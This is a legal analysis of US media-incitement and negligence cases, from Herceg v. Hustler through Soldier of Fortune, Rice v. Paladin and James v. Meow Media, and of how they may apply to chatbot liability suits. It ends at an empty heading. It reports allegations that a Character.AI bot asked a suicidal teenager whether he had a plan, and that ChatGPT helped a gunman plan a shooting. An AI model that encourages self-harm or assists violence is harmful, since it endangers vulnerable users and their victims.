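# Herceg v. Hustler and other media-incitement cases as precedents for chatbot liability

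## The questions a court must answer, and the incitement test in Herceg v. Hustler

A media-incitement suit seeks damages from a publisher, broadcaster, film-maker or game-maker after a member of its audience acted on the material and killed or injured himself or someone else. American judges have heard such suits since the 1970s. The case lawyers cite most readily is *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc* (1987), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a jury award to the mother of a boy who died after reading a magazine article.

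Companies that make chatbots now rely on these decisions. When the mother of a teenage user who killed himself sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-play chatbot service Character.AI, the company replied that courts had "consistently" used the First Amendment to dismiss such claims against media and technology companies, as quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The judge in that suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE. In a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says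 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The older suits are a mixed lot. The law professor Ausness (2000), in *The Application of Product Liability Principles to Publishers*, separated claims about a publication's information from claims about its ideas or point of view. Among the latter he distinguished publications that allegedly help someone commit a crime, those whose violent scenes someone copies, and those that merely inspire violence. Whatever the type, a judge has to deal with four questions:

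1. Does the First Amendment protect the words unless they amount to incitement?
2. Does a lower standard apply to this kind of speech, as it does to advertising?
3. Does state law impose a duty of care on the speaker, or treat the content as a product?
4. Do the answers hold when the words come from a chatbot?

Judges need not answer these questions in that order. Many start with state law, because a suit that fails there because the defendant owed no duty never requires a constitutional ruling. In *James v. Meow Media*, a suit over a school shooting, the judges found no duty. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Dismissal of video game lawsuit upheld on appeal* (2002) quotes a warning from the case about constitutional problems "that ought to be avoided". In *DeFilippo v. NBC* (1982), about a child who died imitating a televised stunt, the Supreme Court of Rhode Island instead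 held that the First Amendment barred recovery, without examining the negligence and product claims. The choice matters because a state legislature can create a duty that judges have declined to recognise, but it cannot undo a ruling that the Constitution forbids liability.

### Four pieces of legal background

Negligence is a claim that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the harm. A publisher's duty depends on whether it knows or should know that its audience will rely on the content or act on it, according to Freedom Forum's *When Publishers Are Responsible for Harm*, a guide to these suits. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury usually decides whether this kind of harm was foreseeable.

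A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a suit early because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. When Hustler filed one in the early 1980s, a federal judge could grant it only if the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would entitle her to relief. The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and now requires the complaint to allege facts that make the claim plausible. The incitement claim in *Herceg* reached a jury under the old test but might not today.

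A lower court must follow binding precedent and may follow persuasive precedent, which comes from another jurisdiction. The US Supreme Court binds every American court on the meaning of the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit, which decided *Herceg*, binds only the federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a judge in Florida or California would follow the case only if she found it convincing. California's highest court has final authority over that state's negligence law, but not over the meaning of the federal Constitution.

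The First Amendment restrains government, but it can also protect a publisher sued by a private person, such as a bereaved parent. Alabama's courts held otherwise when a Montgomery city commissioner won a libel award against the *New York Times*. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because a court that orders damages is applying a state's rule of law, even when a private person brings the suit. The justices thought that damages could deter speakers more than prosecution does. The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and a civil defendant has neither the benefit of proof beyond reasonable doubt nor any protection against a second suit over the same publication. The Court still allowed public officials to win libel suits if they prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded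 whether it was. This raised the degree of fault they must prove without barring their suits, and plaintiffs in incitement suits have asked for some comparable middle position ever since.

### The suit against Hustler

In August 1981 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a two-page article about a sexual practice that often kills those who try it. In an editor's note that readers would probably see first, the magazine told them in capital letters not to attempt it. The article opened with one victim's death and, by the judges' count, warned at least ten times that the practice was dangerous, self-destructive or deadly. It also described the pleasure people seek from the practice and detailed how they go about it. The article ran in a series that promised to lessen readers' inhibitions and make them better lovers.

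Troy D., who was fourteen, read the article and tried the practice. His friend Andy V. found him dead the next morning, with the magazine open to the article nearby. Troy's mother, Diane Herceg, and Andy V. sued in federal court in Houston for negligence and product liability. They also invoked two doctrines that courts had developed for physical hazards, attractive nuisance (dangers that tempt children) and dangerous instrumentality (things like explosives).

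The trial judge, Gabrielle McDonald of the federal court for the Southern District of Texas, rejected all of these in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1983). She knew of no court that had treated the content of a magazine as a product, and she thought an article was easy to distinguish from gunpowder or poison, which have an obvious physical effect. Outside defamation, the only cases she found in which a publisher owed a duty for its contents involved the federal government as a maker of navigational charts, though she noted an unreported suit, settled for $1.1 million, over a school textbook that recommended an alcohol whose vapours exploded and injured a student.

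The judge thought the plaintiffs might conceivably prove that the article was directed to producing the death and likely to produce it, so she gave them ten days to add a claim of incitement. Hustler moved to dismiss that claim too. She denied the motion in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc* (S.D. Tex. 1984) because whether the article met the incitement test depended on facts still to be found at trial. Incitement was the only claim the jury heard. Expert witnesses for each side disputed whether the article implicitly advocated the practice and whether it was likely to lead readers to try it. The jury awarded Diane Herceg $69,000 in actual damages and $100,000 in exemplary (punitive) damages. It awarded Andy V. $3,000 for what he suffered on finding the body and $10,000 in exemplary damages.

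### How the Fifth Circuit reasoned

Hustler appealed, and on 20 April 1987 the Fifth Circuit reversed. Appeals judges ordinarily leave a jury's findings alone, but in speech cases they must review the record for themselves. Judge Alvin Rubin, writing for two of the three judges, accepted the jury's factual findings that Troy had read the article immediately before the fatal act and that his reaction did not come from any clinical abnormality. Hustler therefore won even though the judges accepted that the article had prompted what the boy did.

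The remaining question was whether the article was incitement in the constitutional sense. The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally, where he said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating crime as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

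Hustler argued that this test governed, and the plaintiffs assumed that it might. Rubin then set out what they would have had to prove:

1. The practice was a lawless act.
2. Hustler advocated it.
3. The advocacy was strong enough to count as incitement.
4. It urged readers to act imminently, and not at some later date.

The list omits likelihood, which is half of the *Brandenburg* test and was probably the plaintiffs' best point, since a boy had done what the article described. This made no difference because the claim failed on advocacy. Rubin wrote that even if the article painted the pleasures in glowing terms, no fair reading could make it advocacy, let alone incitement. The plaintiffs objected to the amount of detail. Rubin allowed that detail might matter in another case, but this article had taken its detail from a psychiatrist's paper in a professional journal and was just as specific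 about the danger.

Because the claim failed there, the judges did not decide whether the practice was illegal in Texas, or whether *Brandenburg* covers only the advocacy of crimes. This leaves a large gap for chatbot suits, because suicide is generally not a crime in the United States, although many states punish assisting it. If the exception covers only advocacy of crime, a parent whose child died by suicide may be unable to use it, however directly the words urged the child on.

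Rubin called imminence the crucial element and based his account of it on *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly, with an expletive, that they would take the street later, or again. Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, because the remark was at worst advocacy of illegal action "at some indefinite future time". Two witnesses had also said that he did not seem to be addressing any particular person or group. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had replaced the trial court's reading of the evidence with its own. He argued that a man facing a crowd and shouting that sentence might well have meant something more or less immediate. A similar objection could be made to the appeal in *Herceg*, where two judges read the article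 differently from the jurors who had heard the experts.

A chatbot differs from a magazine on the points that won Hess his case. It replies to one user within seconds, and the user may be deciding at that moment whether to act. A plaintiff with a transcript of such an exchange can answer the objection that the words were addressed to nobody in particular or concerned some vague later date. She will find it harder to show that the words were *directed to* producing the act. In *Hess* the justices looked for words "intended to produce" disorder, and it is not clear whose intention a court should examine when no person composed the reply.

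After applying the incitement test, Rubin doubted that it belonged in the case. Incitement cases usually concern a state's effort to punish someone for rousing a crowd to crime. He quoted John Stuart Mill, who wrote that the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor should be left alone in the press but may deserve punishment when delivered to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. A person reading alone is not a mob, and Rubin doubted that an article no more direct than this one could ever be incitement. This doubt did not help the plaintiffs, because in his view the article fit no other category of unprotected speech and so kept its full protection if it was not incitement.

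The plaintiffs replied that the First Amendment might stop a prosecution without stopping a suit for damages. Rubin, citing *Sullivan*, answered that if Texas could not make the article a crime, it could not impose damages for it. One precedent did favour liability, *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975). On 16 July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ, which had 48 percent of the area's teenage audience, sent a disc jockey around the city in a conspicuous red car and paid cash to the first listener to reach him at each stop. Two teenagers in separate cars missed the prize at one stop and raced after him towards the next, at up to 80 miles an hour, while the station broadcast where he was heading. One of them forced another car onto the centre divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. The jury awarded the driver's family $300,000, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld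 the verdict.

The justices treated the case as ordinary negligence. They found that it was foreseeable that young listeners would race, that the gravity of the danger outweighed any value in the contest, and that the station had created the risk itself, unlike defendants who had merely failed to prevent one. They gave the First Amendment a single paragraph, writing that it does not sanction physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". They may have felt little need to say more, since the US Supreme Court did not clearly extend the First Amendment to purely commercial advertising until the following year.

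The Fifth Circuit found that sentence no help in telling a protected dangerous idea from an unprotected one, and it distinguished the case on the facts. KHJ's announcements were promotional and perhaps had only limited protection. KHJ joked that parents should get their children off the street, and it did not warn contestants to drive carefully. In the court's view, Hustler was not seeking a commercial result with its article, and it told readers to stay away from the practice. These distinctions will not help every chatbot company. *Weirum* involved live messages that kept urging people on while they were already acting, and a chatbot that encourages a user in the middle of a crisis is more like the radio station than the magazine. *Weirum* is also binding in California courts on the question of duty.

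Diane Herceg and Andy V. also argued that a less demanding test should apply to non-political speech that has actually caused harm. Rubin rejected this argument. He wrote that the Supreme Court had generally not ranked protected speech by its worth, and that trying to do so would be "hopelessly complicated" and would leave unpopular speech to the majority's sense of propriety. If a plaintiff could recover by showing that an article about a dangerous idea had negligently helped to cause an injury, he reasoned, an article about crack cocaine or hang-gliding could lead to liability just as easily. He added that mere negligence could no more support liability for incitement than for libel. That comparison is too broad, because states have been free since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) to let private people, as opposed to public officials, recover for libel by proving negligence.

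### What the judges left open

The Fifth Circuit held that this article was not incitement and that the First Amendment therefore barred an award resting on incitement alone. Its remarks about negligence carry less authority because no negligence claim was tried. Judge McDonald had dismissed that claim before trial, the plaintiffs did not appeal the dismissal, and the jury made no findings on it. Judge Rubin wrote that even a valid negligence theory could not have saved the verdict, because Hustler had never had to prepare a defence against one. He also expressly left open whether written material, which is most of what chatbots produce, can ever be incitement, so a later court could still consider that question in a case about text far more direct than Hustler's.

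### Judge Jones's objection

Judge Edith Jones agreed with the reversal only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims. She wrote that the majority's reasoning disturbed her "to the point of despair" because it seemed to prevent any state from making pornographers pay for harm they directly cause.

She objected partly to the order in which the trial court took the questions. *Brandenburg* limits what a state may do to a speaker, but it does not create a right to sue. In her view, the trial court had turned a constitutional limit into a tort, when it should first have asked what wrong Hustler had committed under Texas law. She thought negligence and attractive nuisance were both possible in theory. The three judges were closer on incitement than their tone suggests, because Rubin also thought the incitement analysis was out of place. He concluded that the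 article was still protected, while she concluded that the court needed another standard.

Jones relied on *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), where the Supreme Court let a company recover for a false credit report without meeting the stricter libel rules. The report had gone to a handful of merchants and concerned no public matter, so the Court gave its value as speech less weight against the state's interest in protecting reputation. Jones argued that a state's interest in protecting adolescents' lives is at least as strong. She compared Hustler to the credit report because, in her view, it sold arousal rather than ideas. It also knew that many adolescents read it, and should have known that they may take a warning as an invitation. She did not expect damages to silence anyone, because a publisher could insure against them and this article had produced only one lawsuit.

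She has the stronger argument on whether courts can rank speech. The majority conceded in a footnote that commercial speech already ranked lower, and Rubin himself relied on that ranking to distinguish *Weirum*, so the task cannot be hopeless.

Her case against this particular article is weaker, because she judged it largely by the magazine around it. The article endangered Troy through the information it contained, some of it from a medical journal, and information is the kind of speech the First Amendment most plainly covers. Judge McDonald had noticed this difficulty in 1983, when the plaintiffs called the magazine obscene but drew no causal connection between the obscenity and the death. Jones also did not say how her standard would treat the article on hang-gliding. She said only that this case was not difficult, which gives later publishers no guidance.

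Later Supreme Court decisions have helped both sides. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the justices refused to create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing its value against its harms, which is close to what Jones proposed. But in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a damages suit over a picket near a soldier's funeral, they held that the outcome depended largely on whether the speech concerned a public or a private matter, the distinction Jones took from *Dun & Bradstreet*. That distinction fits a chatbot better than it fit Hustler, because anyone could buy the magazine, while a chatbot's reply to a distressed user goes only to that user and concerns his own life, which makes it more like the credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

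## When publishers have been held liable: advertisements and instructions

Federal appeals courts have let suits succeed or go to trial without proof of incitement in two situations. In one, a magazine printed an advertisement that looked on its face like an offer to commit crimes. In the other, a publisher intended its instructions to help criminals.

The two leading advertising cases both concern *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine about mercenaries and military affairs. In each case, someone found a killer through a classified ad placed by a man looking for work. The victims' families sued the magazine for negligence and won before juries, but only one verdict survived appeal.

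### Two murders and two verdicts

*Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (Fifth Circuit, 1989) concerned the killing of Sandra Black of Bryan, Texas. Her husband had asked at least four friends or co-workers to kill her or help him do it before he answered an advertisement by John Wayne Hearn, who shot her in February 1985. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (Eleventh Circuit, 1992), Richard Braun's business partner hired Michael Savage through the magazine. In August 1985, a man who had come with Savage shot Braun dead in the driveway of his home near Atlanta and wounded Braun's sixteen-year-old son.

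| | Fifth Circuit, *Eimann* (Texas law) | Eleventh Circuit, *Braun* (Georgia law) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "EX-MARINES" with weapons, jungle-warfare and pilot's skills sought "high risk assignments, U.S. or overseas" | "GUN FOR HIRE": a "professional mercenary", "very private", offered bodyguard and courier work and "other special skills", with "All jobs considered" |
| Evidence of what the magazine knew | Seven to nine earlier advertisements had links to crimes; the press had covered at least five of the crimes; police had contacted staff about two | The press had linked advertisements to convictions for murder, kidnapping and other crimes; police had contacted staff about two |
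| What the jury had to find | A reasonable publisher would see that the advertisement, alone or in context, "could reasonably be interpreted" as an offer of crime | The advertisement on its face carried a "clearly identifiable unreasonable risk" that it offered serious violent crime |
| Jury's award | $1.9 million compensatory, $7.5 million punitive | $2.375 million compensatory, $10 million punitive (cut to $2 million by the trial judge) |
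| Result | $9.4 million verdict reversed | $4,375,000 affirmed, by two judges to one |

The magazine's president denied at both trials knowing of any link between the advertisements and crime. The evidence against him was much the same each time, so the results must have differed because of the wording of the advertisements and the judges' instructions to the jurors.

In *Eimann*, the jurors could consider the magazine's character, its articles, its readers and its other advertisements. The family's own expert, the forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz, undermined this approach. He had tried to use code words to separate criminal advertisements from lawful ones, but gave up because some advertisements were too ambiguous and others that led to crimes looked harmless. One advertisement linked to a kidnapping and extortion plot had offered only "recovery and collection".

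### The risk-utility formula

Both courts decided how much care the magazine owed by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability of harm without them, and L is the gravity of the harm.

According to the opinion in *Eimann*, *Soldier of Fortune* printed about 2,000 personal-service advertisements between 1975 and 1984, and as many as nine of them, or about one in 222, had played a part in criminal plots. Judge Eugene Davis accepted that this was more than a remote risk and that the harm was grave, but he ruled for the magazine because of the burden it would have faced. The family's lawyer had argued that it should have refused every personal-service advertisement, bland or suggestive.

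The numbers in the following example are illustrative, except for the 2,000 advertisements and the nine crimes. Suppose each crime does $1 million of harm, and refusing the advertisement would prevent the crime one time in five, since a man as determined as Sandra Black's husband might well find another killer. Suppose also that each refusal costs $1,500 in lost fees and lost lawful work.

- **Refuse all 2,000.** The burden is $3 million. The harm prevented is 9 × 1/5 × $1 million, or $1.8 million. The burden is larger, so printing the advertisements was not negligent.
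- **Refuse only those that plainly offer violence.** Suppose there are 40 of these, and that three of the nine crimes came from them. The burden is $60,000 and the harm prevented is $600,000, so printing them was negligent.

The broader duty is fifty times as burdensome but prevents only three times as much harm, because most of the extra refusals affect honest advertisers. But the result depends on how much an advertisement is worth. If each refusal cost $500, the broader duty would cost $1 million, and the magazine would lose under either rule. Davis gave no figures and relied on the importance of advertising in general. He was also setting a rule for all publishers, most of whom run far safer advertisements than *Soldier of Fortune* did.

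### The modified negligence standard

Judge Anderson, who wrote for the majority in *Braun*, agreed that the jury instruction in *Eimann* had asked too much of a publisher, but he upheld the narrower instruction in *Braun*. Under this modified negligence standard, a publisher is liable only if a substantial danger to the public is apparent from the advertisement itself, without investigation. The plaintiff need not prove that the publisher wanted a crime to happen or that the crime was imminent, so this standard is much easier to meet than the incitement test.

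Anderson thought Savage's advertisement met this standard. The phrase "gun for hire" was not enough alone, because someone might use it as a joke or a metaphor. But Savage had also promised privacy, listed two legitimate jobs that involve a gun, and added unnamed "special skills" and a willingness to consider anything. To support reading this as an offer to commit crimes, Anderson cited Savage's testimony that most of the 30 to 40 people who called him each week wanted him to commit one. He reasoned that the publisher could recognise the offer as easily as its readers had.

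That last argument applies equally to Hearn's advertisement, which both courts considered innocuous on its face. Hearn testified that about 90 percent of his callers also wanted something illegal, so if readers' responses show what an advertisement plainly means, his meant much the same thing as Savage's. Judge Eschbach, who dissented in *Braun*, accepted the majority's legal standard but found Savage's words ambiguous. He also doubted that the jury instructions were clear enough for jurors to apply the standard.

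### Why it mattered that these were advertisements

Davis did not decide the First Amendment question in *Eimann*, because he found that the magazine had breached no duty under Texas law. Anderson had to decide it, and his answer depended partly on the kind of speech involved. Commercial speech, which proposes a transaction, gets less constitutional protection than other speech, and none if the transaction is illegal. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that a city may forbid a newspaper to run a want ad for narcotics.

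One common reason for giving advertising less protection is that advertisers, who stand to profit, are hard to discourage. Anderson recognized that this reasoning does not apply to a magazine, which earns little from any one ad and may drop a lawful one to avoid a lawsuit. He therefore imposed no duty to investigate ads and required the danger to be apparent from their words. He took the model from *Gertz*, the libel case that lets private people recover for negligence. The Supreme Court had stressed there that the statement itself must warn a careful editor of the danger to someone's reputation.

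Anderson's ruling covers compensatory damages only. He noted that *Gertz* requires more than negligence for punitive damages, but the magazine had waived the point by leaving it out of its opening brief. At oral argument, the magazine's lawyer said the compensatory award alone would put it out of business. The court therefore left the $2 million in punitive damages in place without deciding whether the Constitution allowed them.

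Commentators disagreed about the decision. Babb (1993), in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc*, thought it struck "the correct balance" between the flow of commercial information and the need to keep deadly advertisements out of print. Tatro (1993), in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune*, called it a dangerous precedent because publishers who cannot predict how a jury will read an advertisement will refuse harmless ones. He also cited *Sullivan* for the principle that a state cannot impose damages for speech it could not punish as a crime.

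*Sullivan* does not help the magazine much, since a state can make it a crime to advertise murder for hire. Tatro's point about juries is stronger. Appeals judges can correct a jury that reads too much into an advertisement, but the judges in *Braun* could not agree on what the words plainly meant, and a publisher has to decide before printing. *Braun* requires publishers only to read what they print, so the Los Angeles Times editorial *A Hit Job on Publications?* is less fair when it objects that they cannot vouch for every product or discern an advertiser's intent.

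### Instructions for murder

In January 1992 James Perry of Detroit ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from the publisher Paladin Press. In March 1993 he murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired him. Perry followed a number of the manual's instructions, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

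Paladin asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial on facts that neither side disputes. It wanted the court to hold that the First Amendment was a complete defence whatever its intentions had been, so for the purposes of that motion alone it made some extraordinary concessions. They appear in full in the Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997). Paladin stipulated that:

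1. it had marketed its books to attract and assist criminals;
2. it had intended and known that criminals would use them, on receipt, to plan and carry out murder for hire;
3. by selling them to Perry, it had assisted him in these murders.

In return, the relatives conceded that Paladin also sold to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasised about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had not known of Perry's plan.

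The trial judge applied the incitement test and dismissed the claim. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he pointed out that Perry had killed a year after buying the book and that it contained no command to kill immediately. On appeal Judge Luttig rejected both the result and the test. He wrote that *Brandenburg* protects the abstract advocacy of lawbreaking, but not teaching someone how to commit a particular crime in order to help him commit it. Courts had long upheld convictions of people who helped others file false tax returns by telling them what to write, and in *United States v. Barnett* (1982) the Ninth Circuit had refused a First Amendment defence to a man who sold instructions for making illegal drugs. In such cases the words are part of the crime, so it does not matter whether the crime was imminent. Maryland also allows a victim to sue someone who aids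 or encourages the person who directly caused the harm, so the relatives had a claim under state law.

Luttig limited this theory to intentional assistance. He assumed that the First Amendment may protect a publisher who merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse its information, but not one whose purpose is to assist a crime. Paladin had stipulated that it had that purpose. It later argued that by "intended" it meant only that it expected criminal use, but Luttig held it to the stipulation. He added that even without the stipulation, jurors could infer the purpose from the book's declared aim, its encouragement of killing, its marketing and its lack of any plausible lawful use.

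Luttig also used intent to distinguish *Rice* from suits like *Herceg*. Media companies had warned that a ruling against Paladin would make them liable whenever someone copied what they described. Luttig replied that in a "copycat" case the reader misuses the material, whereas Perry had used *Hit Man* exactly as Paladin intended. *Hustler* is protected under this distinction because it had repeatedly told readers not to try the practice. *Hit Man* also carried warnings, including "for academic study only!", but Luttig thought Paladin had added them to titillate readers. Courts must therefore ask whether a publisher meant its warning before treating it as a defence.

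No jury decided whether Paladin was liable. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Hit Man Manual*, the relatives settled with Paladin's insurer, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book. The entry also describes a 2001 Oregon suit over an attempted contract murder, which a federal court allowed to proceed even though Paladin had not made the same stipulations. The stipulations were therefore less essential than Luttig's remarks about a case "unique in the law" might suggest, though the manual was unusually blatant.

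### How far these decisions reach a chatbot

*Braun* concerns advertisements, and a chatbot's replies are not advertisements. Charging users for the service does not by itself make the replies commercial speech, just as charging readers does not make a newspaper's articles commercial speech. A reply to a user who describes his despair does not propose a transaction. A plaintiff can still borrow Anderson's reasoning, because he took the negligence standard from a libel case about fully protected speech. But she would have to overcome the Fifth Circuit's remarks against negligence in *Herceg* to extend that standard to physical injury from such speech.

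The chatbot also composes the words itself. Anderson worried that a magazine would readily drop other people's advertisements. A chatbot company sells its answers, so it has more reason to keep giving them, which weakens the objection that liability would lead to self-censorship. But the problem in *Eimann* remains, because a company liable for every reply that someone might misuse would have to refuse a vast number of ambiguous questions, most of them from people with harmless purposes.

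The best argument for plaintiffs is that a chatbot receives the user's messages. The man who wanted Richard Braun dead never contacted *Soldier of Fortune*. A Character.AI chatbot allegedly asked a fourteen-year-old who later killed himself whether "he had a plan" for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). If a transcript shows such an exchange, the danger is apparent on its face, without investigation. The company might answer that the user's messages are context, which the jury in *Braun* could not use against the magazine. That answer is weak for messages in the same conversation, because the chatbot's reply responds to them, but stronger for messages the user wrote weeks before.

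The magazine's advertising manager spoke to Savage several times before his ad ran, while usually no employee reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. A judge would therefore face the harder question of whether a company is responsible for noticing a danger that only its software could have detected.

*Rice* fits less well, because a chatbot company will rarely have the purpose of assisting a crime. In their casebook edition of the opinion, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask whether someone who teaches another person to make a bomb for clearing tree stumps is liable if the pupil later uses one on a person. Under Luttig's approach, the teacher is probably not liable, and neither is a chatbot company whose system answers a question that looks innocent. The case is closer if the user told the chatbot his plan, as a plaintiff in a shooting suit such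 as *Joshi v. OpenAI* might try to show. The software would then have had information about the crime that Paladin lacked, although the company would still lack Paladin's purpose. Luttig justified a strict intent requirement partly by the needs of those who publish to "large, undifferentiated audiences", whereas a chatbot replies privately to one user. He also listed soliciting a suicide among the crimes that people commit through words. A plaintiff could therefore try Luttig's theory in a state that punishes soliciting a suicide, even though *Herceg* left open whether the incitement exception covers suicide.

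*Braun* binds the federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama on what the First Amendment permits. One of them is the Middle District of Florida, where the mother sued Character Technologies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). *Braun* does not settle whether a chatbot company owes a duty of care, because Anderson took the magazine's duty from Georgia law. He relied on *Bradley Center v. Wessner* (1982), which described a duty owed "to all the world" not to create unreasonable risks. In *Dep't of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a suit over the exposure of personal data, the Supreme Court of Georgia disapproved that language, writing that it "was not a correct statement of the law", as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra. *Braun*'s finding of a duty is therefore doubtful even in Georgia, and a plaintiff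 suing under Florida law must establish a duty under that law before the First Amendment ruling can help her.

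## Duty, foreseeability and products: James v. Meow Media and the ChatGPT shooting suit

In the Sixth Circuit's *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002), three families sued companies under Kentucky law over a school shooting and lost because the companies owed the victims no duty of care. OpenAI now makes a similar argument in the suit over the shooting at Florida State University.

### The Heath High School shooting

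On 1 December 1997 Michael Carneal, a fourteen-year-old freshman at Heath High School in Paducah, Kentucky, carried a pistol and five shotguns into the school lobby and fired into a crowd of students. He killed Jessica James, Kayce Steger and Nicole Hadley and wounded five others. Investigators found that he regularly played *Doom*, *Quake* and similar games. He also had a tape of *The Basketball Diaries*, a film in which a student briefly dreams of killing his teacher and classmates, and had visited pornographic websites.

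The girls' parents sued the companies behind the games, the film and the websites. They argued that this material had made Carneal insensitive to violence, that the companies should have known it could do this to young people, and that the violent content was a product defect. The trial judge dismissed the suit before hearing any evidence, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed. No Kentucky court had decided such a claim, so Judge Danny Boggs, who wrote the opinion, had to predict how Kentucky's courts would rule, and they are free to disagree with his prediction.

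### Why the companies owed no duty

In Kentucky everyone owes everyone else ordinary care to prevent foreseeable injury. The judge decides what was foreseeable for this purpose, and Boggs acknowledged that the test is loose. Kentucky's courts had called it "essentially a policy determination". They had held that a bar serving a drunk customer should foresee a road accident but not a shooting, because a shooting is much less likely, but they never fixed how unlikely an injury must be before it stops being foreseeable.

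Boggs had one close precedent, *Watters v. TSR* (1990), in which his court had rejected a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons led her son to shoot himself. He reasoned that of the millions of people who shoot characters on a screen, at most a handful shoot classmates, so Carneal's reaction was too "idiosyncratic" for the companies to anticipate. He then conceded that this looked like "little more than an assertion", that experts might plausibly testify that violent games affect unstable boys, and that it was "not utter craziness" to predict that someone like Carneal existed.

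Boggs therefore relied on policy. He reasoned that people may generally assume others will not commit deliberate crimes, partly because the threat of punishment deters most people. He also thought that making a third party pay for a crime it did not intend would suggest that the criminal was not fully responsible.

Courts make exceptions. A defendant with a special relationship to the victim, such as custody or a contract, may have to guard against another person's crime. Some states also require certain professionals to act when they learn that someone intends to harm a particular person. The best-known example is California's *Tarasoff* decision (1976), about a patient who told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later did so. Finally, a defendant may be liable for sharply raising the risk of a crime, by giving a small child a gun or by giving an adult the means to commit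 a crime that he is obviously planning.

The companies in *James* had never heard of the girls or of Carneal. In every case Boggs could find where a defendant was liable for raising the risk of a crime, the defendant had been "specifically aware of the peculiar tendency of a particular person" to commit a crime with what the defendant supplied. No court had treated ideas and images as the tools of a crime, and Boggs was "loath" to do so.

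The conclusion that the companies owed no duty is a holding because it disposed of the negligence claim. Much of what Boggs wrote next about that claim was unnecessary to the outcome.

### Causation, speech and products

The trial judge's second reason for dismissing the negligence claim was that Carneal's decision to kill was a superseding cause, meaning a later independent act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Boggs thought this was probably right but did not decide it. In Kentucky, a crime is not a superseding cause if it was foreseeable. Kentucky courts did not relieve a landlord of liability when an arsonist lit rubbish the landlord had left piled against a shop, but they did relieve the manufacturer of a drain cleaner that an attacker sprayed in someone's face.

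Boggs discussed the First Amendment question at length but expressly left it undecided. He treated the constitutional doubts as one more policy reason against finding a duty. He thought the material was not incitement, because the companies did not intend violence and a "glacial process of personality development" is not imminent.

Boggs's more original point concerned the use of negligence law to regulate speech. When a legislature restricts what children may see, judges can read the statute and check whether it is narrow enough. A jury gives only its verdict, and Boggs asked "[w]ho would know what omission the jury relied upon" when it found a company negligent. The U.S. Supreme Court has since made it difficult to impose such restrictions by statute too. In 2011 it held that video games are protected speech and struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to minors.

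Boggs had to rule separately on the product claim, because strict product liability does not depend on a breach of the duty of care. The parents pointed out that cassettes and game cartridges are tangible objects, and they compared internet transmissions to electricity, which a federal court in Kentucky had treated as a product. Boggs agreed that the maker of an exploding cassette would be strictly liable. But the parents were complaining about the words and images on the cassette, which he held are not products.

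Two federal trial judges had already dismissed similar suits that year. *Movie and Video Game Companies Win Dismissal in Columbine-Related Suit* reports that in *Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment, Inc.* (D. Colo. 2002), which arose from the Columbine school shooting, Chief Judge Lewis Babcock reached the same conclusions as Boggs on duty and products. He also held that the killings were a superseding cause and that the First Amendment barred every claim. In *Wilson v. Midway Games, Inc.* (D. Conn. 2002), the court dismissed a suit by the mother of a thirteen-year-old whose friend had stabbed him. She had argued that *Mortal Kombat* differed from other entertainment because it was interactive, Out-Law reported.

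### The suits over the Florida State University shooting

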